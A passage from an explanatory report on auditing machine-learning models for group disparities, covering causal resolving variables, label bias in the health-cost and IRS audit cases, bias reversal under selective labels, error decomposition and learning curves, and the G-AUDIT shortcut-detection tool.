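Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, turned this into a theorem about causal graphs. They start from a dispute over admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men but a slightly higher rate after adjusting for department, because they had applied to more competitive departments. Someone who accepts choice of department as a legitimate reason for the overall gap is treating it as a *resolving variable*. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if a path of arrows in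 the graph leads from group to decision without passing through a resolving variable.

Whether to accept a variable as resolving is a value judgement. In a later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) cautions that the root cause at Berkeley may have been departments with discriminatory policies or a hostile environment for women.

The theorem assumes that the auditor knows the joint distribution of group, outcome and features, and has already decided which features are resolving. Even then, no observational criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. The same holds for the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds.

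In the proof, the auditor sees both *X*₂ and *X*₃ in each of two scenarios. In Scenario II, income *X*₃ comes first, and *X*₂ is *X*₃ − *A*. In Scenario I, *X*₂ comes first, and *X*₃ is *A* + *X*₂. The data have the same distribution in both scenarios. If *X*₃ is a resolving variable, Scenario II has no unresolved discrimination, because the best predictor is *X*₃ itself and group *A* affects it only through income. Scenario I does have unresolved discrimination, because the best predictor combines *A* with *X*₂, so group affects the score along paths that avoid *X*₃.

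Features do sometimes rule an explanation out. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) suppose that two groups truly have equal rates of good outcomes and ask whether one kind of fault could have produced the unequal data. A skewed sample always could have. In the loan table, the odds of repayment are 600 to 400 in group A and 500 to 500 in group B. If the true rates were equal, a sampling process that favoured repayers over defaulters 1.5 times as strongly in group A as in group B would produce this difference.

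Wrong labels can sometimes be ruled out as the only cause of a disparity. Favier and colleagues give an invented dataset of 63 men and 37 women with bachelor's, master's or doctoral degrees. Every man with a doctorate has a good outcome, and no man with a bachelor's degree does. Random labelling errors among men would have left some exceptions, so the men's labels must be right, and their true rate of good outcomes is 45 in 63, or 71%. Among women, nobody with a bachelor's degree has a good outcome and two thirds of those with doctorates do, so errors can have hidden at most a third of the women's good outcomes. Since 10 of the 37 women have a recorded good outcome, their true rate is at most 15 in 37, or 41%, and labelling errors alone can't explain the gap between men and women.

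This relies on the assumption that errors depend only on a person's sex and true outcome. In the loan example they also depended on the branch, so an auditor who assumed this would be using the wrong test. Even if the assumption held, the loan table would not rule out wrong labels. With high or low income as the only feature, the same calculation allows any shared repayment rate from 43% to 62.5%.

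Engineers who try to learn the labelling errors from the data face the same difficulty. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a system in which users write down how they think bias entered the data. When the system has to learn both the classifier and the size of the bias, more than one combination of the two fits the data equally well, so the best classifier can't be determined from the data alone. Users can avoid this by making a stricter assumption, for example that the labels for one group are always correct.

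### Biased decisions can produce a model that favours the group

So far the lender has known the outcome for everyone, but in practice it usually knows only whether the people it approved repaid. This is known as the *selective labels* problem. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that when loan officers are biased against group B, a model trained on their loans can be biased in favor of group B.

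Suppose 300 applicants from group B have identical files, but loan officers learn more about them in interviews and don't record it. A hundred have a 90% chance of repaying, a hundred have a 70% chance and a hundred have a 50% chance. An unbiased officer who requires at least a 60% chance approves 200 of them, and 80% of those repay. A biased officer who requires at least 80% from group B approves only the strongest 100, and 90% of those repay. A model trained on the biased officer's loans will predict a 90% repayment rate for people in group B with this file. If group A has the same mix of applicants and faces the 60% requirement, the model will score applicants from group B higher than applicants from group A with the same file.

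Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. In their model, a decision-maker approves people whose estimated chance of success is at least *c*, but requires at least *c* + *τ* from one group, where *τ* measures the bias. As *τ* rises, the decision-maker rejects the previously approved members of that group with the lowest estimated chances, so the average outcome among those still approved can only rise or stay the same.

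The result depends on what the lender trains the model to predict. If it predicts officers' approvals, the biased officer lowers the figure for these 300 people from 67% to 33%. If the lender counts everyone who was refused as a defaulter, the "repayment" rate falls from 53% to 30%. The model inherits the bias in both cases, but the same prejudice can raise or lower a group's score depending on how an engineer sets up the training.

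Rambachan and Roth tested this on New York police records of street stops from 2008 to 2013, including more than 350,000 searches. Bias here means searching Black people on weaker grounds. They varied the bias in the data by treating some searches as if they had never happened, and trained models on each version. As the bias grew, models that predicted whether a search would find contraband became more favourable to Black people, placing fewer of them in the top half for risk, while models that predicted the decision to search placed more of them there.

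Bias reversal occurs only when the decision-makers have useful information that is missing from the file, their bias takes the form of a different threshold, and the outcomes are accurate, so it would not apply to an officer who fabricates evidence. The main result also assumes that the model can use group membership. If the model has neither group membership nor features that reveal it, the effect on the gap between groups can be the opposite. Reversal does not make a model fair or accurate. In the lending example, the officer's bias pushes the estimate further from the true average of 70%.

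An auditor therefore can't infer even the direction of an earlier bias from the direction of a model's disparity. Researchers who study police conduct directly have a similar problem. *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) examines studies that use records of stops or arrests to measure discrimination in what police do next, such as using force. These studies can severely underestimate that discrimination if racial bias affected who was stopped.

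### What would tell the explanations apart

Extra assumptions can help show which stage is responsible. A causal graph implies that some variables are independent once we know others. In Scenario II, for example, knowing a person's group doesn't help predict repayment once we know their income. *Faithfulness* is the assumption that the data contain only the independences the graph implies, and none that arise because effects happen to cancel exactly. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their two graphs imply different independences, so the graphs can produce the same data only if faithfulness fails.

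Kilbertus and colleagues argue that exact balance arises naturally when people design predictors, which weakens the objection that it would be a rare coincidence. In Scenario I, group adds no information about the outcome once we know the score, because the score already combines group and *X*₂ in the best proportions. Training a model to be accurate pushes it towards this balance. An auditor who assumed faithfulness and had only the groups, scores and outcomes would therefore choose Scenario II even if Scenario I were true.

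Even when faithfulness holds, it only narrows the possibilities to a *Markov equivalence class*, a set of graphs that all imply the same independences, and this set may contain several graphs. It also doesn't help an auditor check the loan labels, because the true outcomes are not recorded. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) treats fairness as a statistical test of a causal hypothesis. The analyst's assumptions fix the range of possible causal models in advance, so the reliability of the result depends on how well that range was chosen.

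An auditor could also assume that the groups truly have the same rate of good outcomes. In the loan example, this would rule out the real difference, the wrong incomes and the ignored feature, because group B's true repayment rate is 50% in all three. Wrong labels and a skewed sample would remain possible. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) uses this assumption to show when a fairness constraint can recover an accurate model, but notes that it may not be realistic in all settings. For loans, it would be hard to defend without evidence, since the auditor is partly trying to find out whether the groups really differ.

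Auditors can also query the model by changing one input at a time and recording what happens to the decision. This goes beyond an output audit, and it distinguishes Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios. If the auditor changes only a person's group, from −1 to +1, the score rises by two points in Scenario I and stays the same in Scenario II. But the score would also stay the same in Scenario I if an outside supplier had already combined group and *X*₂ into a single "credit index" and the model used only that index.

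Queries show which inputs a model uses, and how. For the loan model, they would show that it penalises customers of one branch and ignores the second-job column, but not whether those customers really default or whether that column predicts repayment. They could not distinguish a real difference from wrongly recorded incomes, because the model uses recorded income the same way in both cases. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which proposes testing individual hiring decisions in this way, describes its results as "model based, not causal" and adds that the method audits only the proxies it is given.

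A trusted second measure of the outcome, such as bank statements, provides a different kind of evidence. The lender could check the statements of 50 recorded defaulters chosen at random from group B. If the labels are wrong in the way described above, about ten of the 50 will have repaid, and the chance of finding none is less than 1 in 70,000. Finding none would therefore rule out that explanation but leave the other four. The health-care algorithm that used past spending in place of medical need had this kind of fault in its labels. According to Favier and colleagues, Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score, which nobody could have found from the cost records alone.

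The remaining explanations need other checks. A complete list of past borrowers would reveal the 250 missing repayers, and payslips would reveal the 100 wrong incomes. Retraining the model with the second-job column would show whether it then approves 100 more people. If the lender found no fault in any check, it would have good reason to think the difference was real, although a fault nobody had thought of could still be responsible.

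The auditors of Barcelona's employment agency had little evidence of this sort. The agency's own records had gaps, and *Applied and Filtered* reports that the company behind the search platform gave neither the agency nor the auditors its matching and ranking rules or the results of any fairness tests it had run.

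## How can one tell whether the labels are at fault?

The main way to test a label is to compare it with a more trusted measure of the same thing, among people who received the same score from the model. If two groups with the same score do equally well on the recorded label but differ on the trusted measure, the label may be at fault. Researchers have used this test to trace racial bias in a widely used health-care algorithm, and a related method to study US tax audits. The test works only if the trusted measure is reliable.

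### What can go wrong with a label

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) defines *label bias* as measurement error in the outcome that a model learns to predict. Purely random error does limited damage, but error is more harmful when its size or direction differs between groups.

Sometimes the developer has chosen the wrong target, as with the health-care algorithm that predicted spending instead of need. That problem would remain even if the spending records had no errors.

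In other cases the target is right, but the instrument that measures it works differently across groups. For example, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, differences in skin characteristics have led to systematic racial bias in readings from pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen. A model trained on those readings to predict low oxygen would learn the error too.

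Labels can also come from annotators, who are paid to judge each item and may judge groups differently. For example, they may mark a tweet as offensive partly because of its dialect.

These faults call for different repairs: a new target, a corrected instrument, or different annotators and instructions. They can also occur together. When arrests are used as labels for crime, for example, an arrest is not the same as a crime, and police also make arrests more readily in some neighbourhoods than others.

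People can easily confuse a target with its stand-in. In the classroom exercise that Black and colleagues ran, some members of one team described their task as deciding who should receive an organ transplant, and others as predicting who would receive one.

### Comparing people with the same score

Let *R* be the model's score, *C* the recorded label, *H* the more trusted measure and *G* the person's group. The expression E[*C* | *R* = *r*, *G* = *a*] means the average recorded label among members of group *a* whose score is *r*. The auditor checks two equalities:

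E[*C* | *R* = *r*, *G* = *a*] = E[*C* | *R* = *r*, *G* = *b*]

E[*H* | *R* = *r*, *G* = *a*] = E[*H* | *R* = *r*, *G* = *b*]

If the first holds and the second fails, that points to a problem with the label. To see why, suppose *C* and *H* are in the same units, and define the label's error as the label minus the trusted measure. At any given score, a group's average label equals its average on the trusted measure plus its average error. If the groups have the same average label but differ on the trusted measure, their average errors must differ by the same amount in the opposite direction.

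For example, suppose patients with a certain score go on to cost $5,000 each in both groups. If proper treatment would have cost $5,000 for group A and $6,000 for group B, the label understates group B's needs by $1,000 per person.

If the first equality fails too, the model mispredicts its own label for one of the groups, and the features or the training may be partly responsible.

The test shows that the label's error differs between groups, but not that a better label would remove the whole disparity. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows what else matters. It compares a model's scores for male-presenting and female-presenting versions of the same application, when the error in the labels depends only on gender. The model's bias is then

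bias with correct labels + (gap in average label error) × (gap in how male the two versions look to the model).

Suppose past reviewers overrated men by 10 points relative to women. If the features imply a 90% chance that the male-presenting version comes from a man and a 10% chance that the female-presenting version does, the labels add 8 points of bias, but they add none if the features reveal nothing about gender. The first term can be above zero even when every label is correct, so the auditor should also retrain the model on a better label and see what changes.

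### The health-cost algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, did both. They studied a commercial product that used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. By industry estimates, health systems apply products of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital they studied, patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme of extra care, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile for it.

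The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, covering 2013 to 2015. Comparing selection rates would not have suggested bias against Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. They qualified at roughly 1.6 times the rate of white patients.

The comparison with health, however, showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse results at the same score on measures of diabetes, blood pressure, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure, for instance, was 5.7 points higher.

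However, Black and white patients with similar scores had nearly equal costs. At the median score, Black patients later incurred $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the costs were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm was therefore nearly calibrated on cost, the label it was trained to predict, though far from calibrated on health.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. The gap was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Less of the spending on Black patients went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. The researchers suggest barriers such as transport and work, as well as mistrust of doctors and doctors' own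 biases, but their data don't show how much each contributes.

Next they trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table shows who and what fell in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Label | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
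| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. This is strong evidence that the label is a source of bias, because the features and the training method stayed the same. The new label was less effective at finding expensive patients, since the top group's share of costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%.

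The study's more famous figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile, comes from a separate simulation, though it is often mistaken for a result of this retraining. The researchers kept the original algorithm's ranking and swapped healthier white patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally healthy. This involved no new label or model. It relied on patients' actual health, which a model has to predict, and the best retrained model reached only 26.7%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, mistakenly write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced the rise to 46.5%. The mistake is easy to make because the study's abstract attributes that rise to "remedying this disparity".

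The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. On its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%.

### Changing what tax auditors look for

The label is less clearly wrong in a second case, US tax audits. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analysed about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

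Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. To find out why, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits from an IRS program that examines a random sample of taxpayers almost line by line each year. These audits provided an unusually good second measure of how much tax people owed, including people the usual selection process would have passed over.

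The IRS audited Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants even when both had underreported similar amounts of tax, so underreporting alone does not explain the difference. The researchers then simulated different ways of selecting the same number of claimants for audit. Some simulations ranked people by *credit overclaims*, meaning benefits they claimed but were not entitled to, and others ranked them by all the tax they had failed to report.

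| Basis for selection | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the prediction target reverses the disparity. The largest underreporters are disproportionately not Black. Most are people with business income who hide so much of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. Credit overclaims often involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. The audits found such errors on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues think racial differences in family structure may partly explain this, because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child.

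The IRS keeps the details of its selection process confidential, so the conclusion that its target contributes to the disparity is an inference. The inference is reasonable because, according to public documents, the main programme for auditing these claimants looks for ineligible credit claims, and the simulation with that target came close to the real audit rates.

The target explains only part of the gap. Selecting people by their actual overclaims leaves a gap of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.0 in practice, and errors in predicting overclaims probably account for some of the difference.

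Credit overclaims are the right thing to predict if the aim is to stop improper benefit payments, but a poor stand-in if the aim is to recover the most unpaid tax. Predicting unpaid tax instead would raise the cost of the audits almost tenfold, although the additional tax detected would exceed the additional cost. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants.

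The same behaviour can be labelled in different ways. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used the random audits to compare models that predict whether someone has underreported by at least $200 with models that predict the amount. With the number of audits fixed, predicting the amount shifted audits from lower-income to higher-income taxpayers and raised the revenue detected from $3.6 billion to about $10 billion. Keeping the yes-or-no label and imposing fairness constraints during training cut revenue to as little as $0.6 billion.

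The gain depends on the budget. Audits of the richest tenth cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When the researchers fixed spending at $125 million and selected taxpayers without considering what each audit would cost, they detected $2.2 billion by predicting the amount, compared with $3.7 billion by using the yes-or-no label.

### When people write the labels

When labels are human judgements, researchers can run experiments on the annotators. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues examined datasets for detecting hate speech. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The researchers then told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably written in, and those annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweets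 were the same, so the change must have come from the annotators, which shows that at least part of the fault lies in labelling. The experiment doesn't establish which label is correct.

One possible standard is the judgement of the people a message targets. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of a targeted group with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than insiders did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic. No single correction to outsiders' ratings would therefore work for every group.

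In image segmentation, the labels are outlines that annotators draw around an object such as a skin lesion, and a model learns to draw them too. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the outlines are worse for one group. They took 30,000 photographs of faces with existing outlines, shrank the outlines for some of the women, and measured how well the model's outlines overlapped with the reference outlines.

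When the researchers shrank half of the women's outlines, the model's true accuracy was 5.5 percentage points lower for women than for men. When they shrank three quarters, the true gap grew to 17.0 points, but the gap measured against the faulty outlines fell from 11.4 points to 10.0. They call this the "biased ruler" effect, in which faulty labels distort the measurement of fairness as well as the model.

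They also propose a way to look for such faults without any correct outlines. It has the following steps:

1. Split the images into five parts, train a model on four of them, and have it outline the images in the fifth. Repeat this until every image has an outline from a model that did not train on it.
2. Flag the pixels where the model is confident and the annotator's label disagrees.
3. Compare how common these disagreements are in each group, and whether the annotators' outlines tend to be too large or too small.

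When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, the rate of suspected errors was 15.0% for women and about 3% for men, and the method correctly identified the outlines as too small. When all of them were shrunk, the signal weakened because the model had learned to draw women's outlines too small, so the method is least reliable when the bias is most severe.

The check can also flag correct labels as errors when the cases are hard to classify. In a set of real skin-lesion images, the suspected error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before Parikh and colleagues changed any labels. They say that either annotation style or the difficulty of the images could explain the gap. A related check in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) looks for groups in which a model separates positive from negative cases poorly. It has the same weakness, since some groups'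 outcomes may be harder to predict.

### Choosing a second measure

An auditor needs a reason to trust the second measure more than the label. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow a framework for this from the social sciences. A *construct* is something nobody can observe directly, such as a patient's need for care. *Construct validity* is the degree to which measurements are a meaningful and useful guide to the construct.

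"Measurement and Fairness" divides construct validity into seven aspects, several of which bear directly on the choice of label. *Content validity* means that a measure covers the construct and nothing else. Health care cost fails as a measure of health because it also reflects access to care, which a developer could have recognised before training anything. *Predictive validity* means that a measure predicts other things related to the construct. Comparing patients' health at equal scores is one test of this. *Discriminant validity* means that the measure hasn't accidentally captured some other construct.

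To assess discriminant validity, Jacobs and Wallach note that only 18% of the patients the health-care algorithm identified were Black. This is weak evidence because Black patients were a smaller share of the sample. The comparison of patients with equal scores is much stronger evidence.

*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and it can mislead if those measures have the same fault. For example, two risk scores based on arrests would probably agree with each other. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security.

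A version of this objection applies to the health-care study. Its count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, and diagnoses also reflect access to care and doctors' judgement. But the true gap in health is probably larger than the measured one, because Black patients had fewer outpatient visits and doctors may have missed more of their illnesses. Blood tests help because they rely less on doctors' judgement, although results exist only for patients who were tested. The random tax audits are also known to miss some evasion by people with high incomes.

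Often there is no second measure. Nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes, for instance. Developers may then judge a model by how accurately it predicts the recorded label, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that a model can get better at predicting the label while getting worse at predicting the target. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to arrest. Yet that person is also more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending itself, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrest and worsens predictions of crime.

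They derive a general rule for models in which the prediction is linear in the added feature. The developer should leave the feature out if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is positively related to the label and negatively related to the target, or the reverse. The developer can see the feature's relationship to the label in the data, but usually has to assume its relationship to the target.

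An auditor without a second measure can ask how wrong the labels would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain risk score are rearrested in each of two groups, and that everyone rearrested did reoffend. If police catch 80% of reoffenders in group A and 90% in group B, the true reoffending rates are 50% and 44%, so the score is not calibrated across the two groups. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) presents a method for this kind of sensitivity analysis. Using two real criminal justice datasets, the researchers found that even small biases in the labels could call a fairness conclusion into question.

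The other constraint is access to data. Comparing groups at equal scores requires the scores, group membership, the recorded label and the second measure, though a well-chosen sample of people may be enough. Retraining on a new label also requires the individual training records. Obermeyer and colleagues got these from the hospital, and the tax researchers worked with the IRS and the Treasury. Most outside auditors have no such arrangement, so they may be able to show that a label is suspect but not to test a replacement.

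## How can one tell whether data collection is at fault?

Data collection can disadvantage a group even when every label is correct. A lender may have too few records from the group for a model to learn from, or plenty of records that are not typical of the group. It may also know whether loans were repaid only for the applicants its officers approved. An auditor can test for each of these faults but needs more than the model's outputs to do so.

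### Too few records

A model trained on few records picks up quirks of the particular people in them. To check whether this explains a gap in error rates between groups, the auditor can train the model on 1,000, 2,000 and then 4,000 records and plot each group's error rate against the number of records, which gives a *learning curve*. If group B's error is still falling when group A's has levelled off, more records would probably narrow the gap. If both have levelled off at different heights, more records of the same kind would do little to narrow it.

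In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) explain the logic by splitting a model's error into three parts. Suppose the lender draws many training files of the same size from the same population and trains a model on each.

- *Noise* is the error that even the best possible prediction would make with the available features. Two people with identical files may still behave differently.
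- *Bias*, in a narrow statistical sense, is the error that arises because the models' typical prediction differs from the best one. A model that can only draw straight lines will get a curved relationship wrong however many records it has.
- *Variance* is the error that arises because individual models depart from the typical prediction, each having learned from a different file.

The average error for group *a* is then

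γ*ₐ* = *Nₐ* + *Bₐ* + *Vₐ*

and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

Γ = |(*N*₀ − *N*₁) + (*B*₀ − *B*₁) + (*V*₀ − *V*₁)|.

Each part suggests a different remedy. The figures below are invented.

| Part of the error | Group A | Group B | Difference | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 11% | 14% | 3 points | Better features |
| Bias | 3% | 4% | 1 point | A more flexible type of model |
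| Variance | 2% | 8% | 6 points | More records, especially from group B |
| Total | 16% | 26% | 10 points | |

More records could remove up to six points of this gap, but three would remain even with unlimited records and a perfectly flexible model. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, closing the gap requires either new information or a model that departs from the best available predictions. In practice, the second option often means making worse predictions for the group that is easier to predict.

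Bias, variance and noise are easier to define than to measure. An auditor can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data, but separating noise from bias requires further assumptions and is hard when there are many features. For yes-or-no decisions, the formula also weights the parts. Where the typical prediction is wrong, a model that departs from it is right, so variance reduces the error there. The weight on noise also depends on the model, so the noise term is not purely a property of the data.

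Learning curves avoid some of this difficulty. Chen and colleagues assume that with enough records, a group's error follows

error = α*n*^(−β) + δ,

where *n* is the number of records and α, β and δ are constants fitted for each group. The first term shrinks as records accumulate. The floor δ combines noise with any bias that unlimited data would not remove. If the floors are equal, the gap comes from a shortage of records. The auditor has to extrapolate to find the floor, however, and the estimate can be poor if the curve is still falling steeply at the largest sample available.

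One study tested whether more training data would narrow the gaps between a model's error rates for men and women. It used US census data for 32,561 people and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. On the full data, the model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, a gap of 6 percentage points. Curves fitted to the error rates at different training set sizes implied that about 4 points would remain with unlimited data. The model also wrongly classed 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women as high earners, a gap of about 8 points that was projected to stay about the same with unlimited data. A shortage of records may therefore explain part of the first gap but probably none of the second. Even the first gap is uncertain,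 because the margin of error on the women's rate was 6.4 points, about as large as the gap.

The researchers looked for groups on which the model did especially badly, to see where better features might help. Among executives and managers, it missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. They suggest that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could narrow the difference.

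A group's size is a poor guide to whether it has enough records. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 70.8% of the data, but the model had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%.

### Removing records compared with corrupting labels

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports a more direct experiment. The researchers removed some or all of a disadvantaged group's records from the training data, retrained the model, and tested it on people from every group. Separately, they kept all the records but changed some of the group's labels from favourable to unfavourable. The table gives the resulting gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points, for four of the eight comparisons.

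| Data and disadvantaged group | Original gap | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels flipped | All favourable labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, people with dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Employment, people who are not white | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

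Removing every woman from the income data did about as much damage as mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women, but removing the whole group from the employment data made no measurable difference. The researchers conclude that people overemphasize underrepresentation and that wrong labels matter more. They propose that developers publish a "data bias profile" that reports measures of underrepresentation, label bias and proxies together.

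The comparison depends on how severe each fault is in practice, since there is no reason to treat an 80% loss of records as equivalent to a 20% error in labels. The researchers removed people at random, so those who remained were still typical of their group. The income and employment results also come from logistic regression, a simple model that needs relatively few examples. Even with 80% of the women removed, the income data would still contain well over a thousand of them, and the model could learn from the men as well. This helps explain why Chen and colleagues found a larger effect of sample size, since they shrank the whole training set and used a more flexible model.

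The paper makes the stronger claim that once 20% of the favourable labels are wrong, it can be better to leave the group out of the training data. Leaving it out narrowed the gap in six of the eight comparisons. But in five of those six, the change was smaller than its standard deviation across repeated runs, so the evidence is weak.

### Face analysis

Face analysis is the best-known case of people blaming a gap on missing records. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru could not examine the companies' training data, so they measured the gap without testing what caused it.

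The companies soon released new versions, and in 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the gaps had shrunk considerably. This is consistent with a shortage of dark-skinned women in the original training data, but the companies had changed more than the data. Microsoft, for instance, said it had expanded its training data and improved the classifier.

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer ran a more controlled test in 2020 on face recognition, which matches photographs of the same person and is usually more accurate for men. They trained 42 models with different proportions of men and women in the training data. Equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy, and the gap was smallest when the training data contained more men than women. A shortage of women therefore can't explain the gap in those models. The result does not settle the cause of the *Gender Shades* gap, because the researchers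 studied a different task and varied gender, not skin colour.

### Records that are not typical

Collecting more records does not help if they have the same bias as the existing ones. The basic test is to compare the dataset with a trusted description of the people the system will serve. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to compare how features such as patient age, diagnosis and slide scanner are distributed in the dataset and in the target population. How features vary together also matters. For example, scanner type should not vary with patients' age, though diagnosis may well.

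A file can match the population on every feature an auditor checks and still be skewed. The invented lender's file that left out 250 of group B's repayers might have a normal mix of ages and postcodes. The auditor would find the omission only by comparing the number of repayers in the file with the lender's accounts, and would then have to retrain the model on corrected records to learn whether the omission caused the disparity.

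Testing a model at another site can also reveal that it depends on where its data came from. Lab Manager describes a study in which researchers retrained medical imaging models to be fairer. The retraining worked best on patients from the same hospital, and the fairness gaps reappeared with patients from other hospitals. A fairness result from one hospital may therefore not hold at another, though this doesn't prove that the first hospital's records were faulty.

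### A tool for finding shortcuts in medical data

Unrepresentative records can also give a model a *shortcut*, a clue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of skin cancer images from two clinics. One clinic mainly treated high-risk patients and often placed a ruler in the photograph, while the other was a general practice with a different camera and far fewer cancers. A model trained on these images could treat the ruler or the camera as a sign of cancer. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a model that associated markings doctors had made on the skin with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives when the markings were present.

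Both articles are about G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tool calculates two quantities for each recorded attribute *A*, such as the patient's sex or the year of the image.

*Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label *Y*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*).

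H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the attribute. *Detectability* is how well a model can recover the attribute from the image, text or table. To measure it, G-AUDIT trains a separate model to guess the attribute and calculates how much information the guesses contain about the true values. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut, because it helps predict the label and the model can find it in the data.

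When a disease changes how an image looks, a model might guess the attribute by recognising the disease. To prevent this, the researchers train one attribute-guessing model on malignant cases and another on benign ones. They do not split cases by outcome when the features influence the outcome, as when illness leads to death. Suppose injuries and infections are unrelated but both kill people. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had infections, so looking only at deaths would create a link between the two that does not exist among patients in general.

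The researchers applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out images with missing information. Both measures range from roughly 0 to 1.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
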